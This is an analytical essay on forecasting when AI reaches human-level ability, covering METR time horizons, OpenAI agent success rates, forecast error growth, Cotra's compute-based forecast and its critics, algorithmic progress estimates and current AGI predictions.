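Companies need to know whether AI can do their own work. Researchers tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard expected of an employee.

Naam compared benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap is expected, because an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work and other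 causes.

If AI improved at real work as fast as it does on tests, a 40-fold gap would delay the forecast by only about 5.3 doublings, or 21 months at four months each. Whether it improves that fast matters far more than the size of the gap. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

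Fitting METR's formula to those four percentages, with each task placed in the middle of its range, gives a rough answer:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but they still failed too many short ones. At these rates, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030 and the 80% horizon in the mid-2040s. Four percentages are too few for a serious forecast, and the 80% figures are for tasks much shorter than those in the data. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

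Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models. Work that seemed complete often contained errors that took people a lot of effort to fix. This makes the agents less useful, because checking an answer can take nearly as long as producing one.

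Supporters of extrapolation can point to similar trends outside METR's software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential growth in other areas too, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs, though from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The title of its November study fairly describes the position: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

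A past forecast can look too slow or too fast depending on the measure used. One example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Mowshowitz judges from METR's findings at Anthropic that events are several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the original scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, since AI might speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks.

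Bouchard's other predictions are still open. One was that the valuations of AI companies would inevitably crash because the technology could not meet investors' expectations. A year later they had not crashed, and Anthropic had just held a very successful stock market launch. Bouchard also put the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 below 0.1%. It is too early to test that estimate, but such a low figure leaves almost no room for error about any of the obstacles, and Bouchard has already misjudged how soon language models would contribute new ideas.

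### What the two arguments assume

Extrapolation requires no theory of the brain and no view on how much evolution depended on luck. It also allows for methods nobody has invented yet, as long as they continue the trend. But the forecaster has to assume that the tests cover the abilities that matter, and they are most likely to miss the ability to learn as well as a brain does.

The argument for blind search is directly about that ability, but there is no trend to extend. AutoML-Zero evolved small programs from scratch, while DiscoRL tuned one part of a system that people had designed, so a line through the two results would be meaningless. Any estimate of when blind search could produce human-level AI has to come from an estimate of the computation needed, and those differ by more than 30 orders of magnitude, whereas the extrapolations above differ by less than 20 years.

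Longer tasks would bring the two arguments closer together. METR counts a task as long only if it is a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task. A person who spends a year on such a project learns a great deal that nobody could have explained at the start. To complete year-long projects reliably, an AI system would probably need something close to brain-level learning. If current training algorithms cannot provide it, the trend should slow somewhere between 16 and 2,000 hours, the range the extrapolation has to cross.

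## How many years ahead a forecast can reach

A forecast that AI will complete 2,000-hour tasks by autumn 2028 depends on the recent trend lasting about two more years. The likely error grows with each added year, and a forecast for 2036 depends on some trend or theory holding for ten years.

### Why errors grow

Chance events push progress ahead of its trend or behind it, and their effects build up over time. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from limited data, and a small mistake in its slope causes a larger error the further ahead the forecast reaches.

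Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured both effects in the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. For each year in the records, they fitted a trend to the previous few years, extended it by up to 20 years and compared it with what happened. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to check. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error in the logarithm of the cost is:

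K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

Here t is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the typical size of a random yearly fluctuation. The t reflects the build-up of chance events, and the t²/m reflects the misjudged slope. Taking the square root gives the typical error:

| Years ahead | Typical error with 7 years of data | With 33 years of data |
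|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 K | 1.0 K |
| 3 | 2.5 K | 1.9 K |
| 5 | 3.6 K | 2.5 K |
| 10 | 6.0 K | 3.7 K |
| 20 | 10.8 K | 5.9 K |

Actual errors were about 40% larger, because one good year tends to bring another.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, with K roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. METR has about seven years of time-horizon data, so if AI followed the same rule, a forecast of something ten years away would typically get the date wrong by four and a half years, or about six after the 40% adjustment. A forecast three years ahead would miss by two or three years. This is only a rule of thumb, because time horizons are not costs and have grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved.

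The true errors could be larger. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and left out 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster today can't be sure whether a technology will keep improving or end up like those 13. Even the technologies they kept tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast beyond about 11 years.

Agreement between two forecasting methods helps less than one might hope. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend the trend in cost over time with forecasts that relate cost to total production. The two usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index could likewise be wrong together.

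### The record of long forecasts

We have little evidence on how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for some on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found that very little can be learned from most old forecasts. Many are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess program would count. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Researchers usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so they couldn't tell skilled forecasts from easy ones. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

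Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later scored forecasts that avoid most of these problems in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they did the same for changes to national borders. The score was the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Errors rose as forecasts reached further ahead on both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast for borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat other forecasters, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage (0.097 against 0.092).

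So there is no fixed number of years beyond which forecasting fails, and expertise helps only in some subjects. But the groups were small, with 13 and 34 people, and the researchers deliberately chose things that, unlike AI, change slowly.

Early forecasts of AI did badly. Muehlhauser (2016) reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected AI at adult human level within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first two groups, a majority, were wrong. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine would start an explosive advance in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. These researchers had no decades-long record of measured progress to extend, so their failures are a reason for wide margins today but don't show how many years to add.

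### What went wrong with Cotra's date

Cotra's 2020 report is the best test of a long AI forecast so far, because she published her assumptions and people have since checked several of them. Her median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s and depended on how fast budgets would grow and how fast chips and algorithms would improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, she gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as forecasters now typically expect.

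In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. The table shows yearly growth. The first figure in the first row is calculated from the other two.

| | Cotra and Davidson assumed | Epoch AI measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
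| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. Her large mistake was about algorithms, and she made a smaller one by leaving out the growing length of training runs.

A simple calculation shows how much that mattered. Suppose AI had to go from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 to the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. At growth of 3.6 times a year, that would take 22 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms cuts the time to 13 years, and correcting all the figures cuts it to 12.

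The error grows if progress later slows, as Cotra expected it to once spending neared its limit. If growth drops from 3.6 times a year to 2 times a year after 15 years, AI takes 27 years to cross the gap, until 2047. If growth starts at 10.7 times a year instead, AI crosses it by 2032, before the slowdown begins. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gave 2030.

Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a 2012 classifier fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers could work directly on that benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks the benchmark instead understated progress, because it was an easy task with few improvements left to find. With the study's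 own rate, the simple calculation gives 18 years, so her adjustment explains less than half of the error. She had warned that she'd spent less time on this input than on any other main one.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Alexander's diagnosis relies on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, a figure not everyone accepts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post about large language models by someone who claims no expertise in training them, separates the gains from better learning algorithms, better data and better use of chips. It estimates that learning algorithms, excluding the transformer, have become less than ten times as efficient since 2018. That is about 30% a year, the rate Cotra assumed.

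Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. The post argues in response that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale. If a transformer were 10 times as efficient as an older network at the scale of 2018 and 100 times at the scale of 2025, Epoch's method would find a tenfold improvement between those years without any change to the algorithm. Companies that train larger models do get this gain, but it comes from one idea from 2017, so it is poor evidence that researchers keep finding new ones.

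Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would compound to about 16,000-fold, which is too large to believe, according to the post. It suggests that some gains may be counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and can use only 40%, until its engineers get it back to 60%. Someone who counts the engineers' work as a 1.5-fold better algorithm, and also counts the new chips in full, has counted the same gain twice. The post acknowledges that its reading of Amodei may be wrong, and he knows far more about how companies train these models.

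A program called nanochat gives a concrete case. It matches GPT-2 on a set of tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post's rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving is:

- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 times from running them more efficiently on the chips
- 8 times from better training data

Efficiency grew by about 93% a year excluding hardware, and by about 26% a year counting only the learning algorithm. Either figure could be called "the rate of algorithmic progress".

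The total matters most for predicting when AI reaches human-level performance, so Cotra's forecast was probably too slow whichever breakdown is right. The breakdown matters more for predicting brain-level learning, because better data has to come from people or other models and does not help a blind search find a new learning algorithm.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected Cotra's approach long before Crox checked her figures. He argued that the amount of computation AI needs depends on a method nobody yet knew, so it couldn't be usefully estimated from brains or evolution. He thought a new approach would probably make the calculation irrelevant.

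Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. The product of five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But if one guess could be wrong by a factor of a million, so could the product, however good the other four are. Averaging several anchors solves this problem only if some of them are close to the true requirement.

In a 2026 reassessment on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends the method. He argues that no new paradigm has overturned the calculation, that extra computation has mostly produced the expected gains, and that correcting two growth rates gives a sensible date. He thinks the choice of anchors mattered little because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. He also credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for dates before 2050, which is that either deep learning would pay off sooner or people would have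 decades to find something better.

The defence is persuasive on growth rates, which people can measure, but much weaker on how much computation human-level AI would need, because nobody has built it. Alexander says the corrected date of 2030 fits current expectations, but those expectations could be wrong too.

One participant replied that Alexander had underrated reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering a question. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier GPT model had used about 100 times as much as the one before. On this view, much of the recent progress came from a change that Cotra's model did not include, the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had in mind. Another participant answered that reasoning had provided perhaps two years of nearly free progress. Beyond some point, though, a model that thinks for longer costs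 more than hiring a person, so the long-run trend still depends on training.

Another critic suggested that social pressure had shaped the number, since an institution can commission a long report from a sincere researcher and still get a conclusion that doesn't shock it. Cotra lowered her main estimate of algorithmic progress, and Alexander notes that her smaller errors were all in the same direction. This is consistent with social pressure but also with ordinary caution, and nobody has offered direct evidence of pressure. Because Cotra was open about each assumption, others were able to find the mistake.

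Hobbhahn's criticism is easier to act on. He said in 2022 that Cotra should have used a range of values for how fast algorithms improve and prices fall, because fixed values understated the forecast's uncertainty. In the simple calculation above, letting the growth rate vary from 3.6 to 10.7 times a year gives a range of 12 to 22 years, even with the computation requirement fixed.

### How far to look

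One response to this record is to forecast only the next few years. In 2015, an employer asked someone who later took part in the debate over Cotra's report to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the person described possible paths and refused to give a number. This approach is sensible when a plan can change as events unfold. But someone starting a ten-year project has to assume something about 2036, and that assumption stays hidden if they don't state a probability.

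Others spread their probability over decades, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon. In 2026 he considered 2028 the most likely single year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. A broad distribution is easier to defend than a single date, but, as Alexander points out, uncertainty alone does not favour late dates over early ones.

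A forecaster can also ask how the chance changes from year to year. Tetlock and colleagues give the standard formula. If something has a chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, then:

chance within T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

The next table applies this to ten years with invented figures.

| Chance each year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 65% |
| 10% for four years, then 3% for six | 45% |
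| 3% for four years, then 10% for six | 53% |

The second row follows Shulman's argument that the yearly chance is high while computation grows quickly and falls when that growth slows. The cumulative chance reaches 50% in about 2039 but doesn't reach 75% until about 2062. With a steady yearly chance of 10%, it would reach 75% in about 2040.

The yearly chance of success can fall even without a slowdown, because each failure is evidence that current methods are not enough. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that current methods are enough, with a 25% chance of success each year, or that human-level AI needs a new idea, with a 2% chance. The chance of success in the first year is 13.5%. After four years without success, the first possibility is much less likely, and the chance for the next year falls to about 8%. After ten years without success, it is 3.5%.

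Benson-Tilsen expects the yearly chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to rise. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gives a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the following 10 to 15 years, and a further 40% to 45% in the 45 or so years after that. That is roughly 0.5% a year at first and 1.4% a year afterwards. The increase makes sense if AI needs several ideas that build on one another, since researchers are unlikely to find them all in the first few years. He stresses that he has almost no idea how many are missing.

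### Does blind search support the later years?

Someone who expects growth to slow still needs a reason to assign a 3% probability to each year in the 2030s and beyond. A large enough blind search might seem to provide one, because computation gets cheaper even when budgets stop growing.

By the earlier estimates, 1% of the American economy would buy about 3×10^31 FLOP in 2036. If the price of computation kept falling about tenfold every six years, the same budget would reach the evolution anchor in about 2093. If better methods also cut the requirement by five orders of magnitude, as Cotra assumed, the date would be about 2063.

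Even 2063 looks optimistic, because 10^36 FLOP on the chips assumed earlier would use about 10,000 years of the world's electricity. Running the search on 1% of one year's supply would need chips a million times as efficient. These dates also assume that evolution was not especially lucky and that simulated evolution would not stall.

The search argument therefore supports some probability of human-level AI late in this century but almost none for 2027 to 2036, unless a good algorithm is far easier to find than the evolution anchor implies. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 3% chance of arriving in each year of the early 2030s is relying mostly on new ideas from researchers or AI systems.

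### Current forecasts

The table arranges recent forecasts by their central dates. The first four date from 2026, and Benson-Tilsen's from 2023.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | Over 50% |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | About 76% |
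| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | Over 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Under 40% |
| Benson-Tilsen | AI with very large effects on the world, achieved by learning how to work things out | About 2075 | Roughly 3% to 10% |

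Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions, and about 1,800 to 1,900 people had answered each of these questions by July. Their predictions can change quickly. Within five years, the average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the panel's median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, half of 80%, and the unconditional median is later. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047 on the same condition. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

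The definitions explain part of the spread. If AI must beat professionals in every occupation, the date depends on the hardest occupation, and AI could do most office work years earlier. If it must assemble a model car, the date depends on robots as well as reasoning. Even Kokotajlo's range widens when the goal is superintelligence, with its 90% point in 2195.

The forecasters also disagree about AI itself. Kokotajlo's and the institute's milestones are fairly similar, since both seem to require an AI that can learn unfamiliar work, yet their central dates are at least 20 years apart. But Metaculus and Benson-Tilsen could both be right, the first about "weakly general AI" in 2028 and the second about 2075, because a system could pass every test on the Metaculus list and still be unable to form the new ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind.
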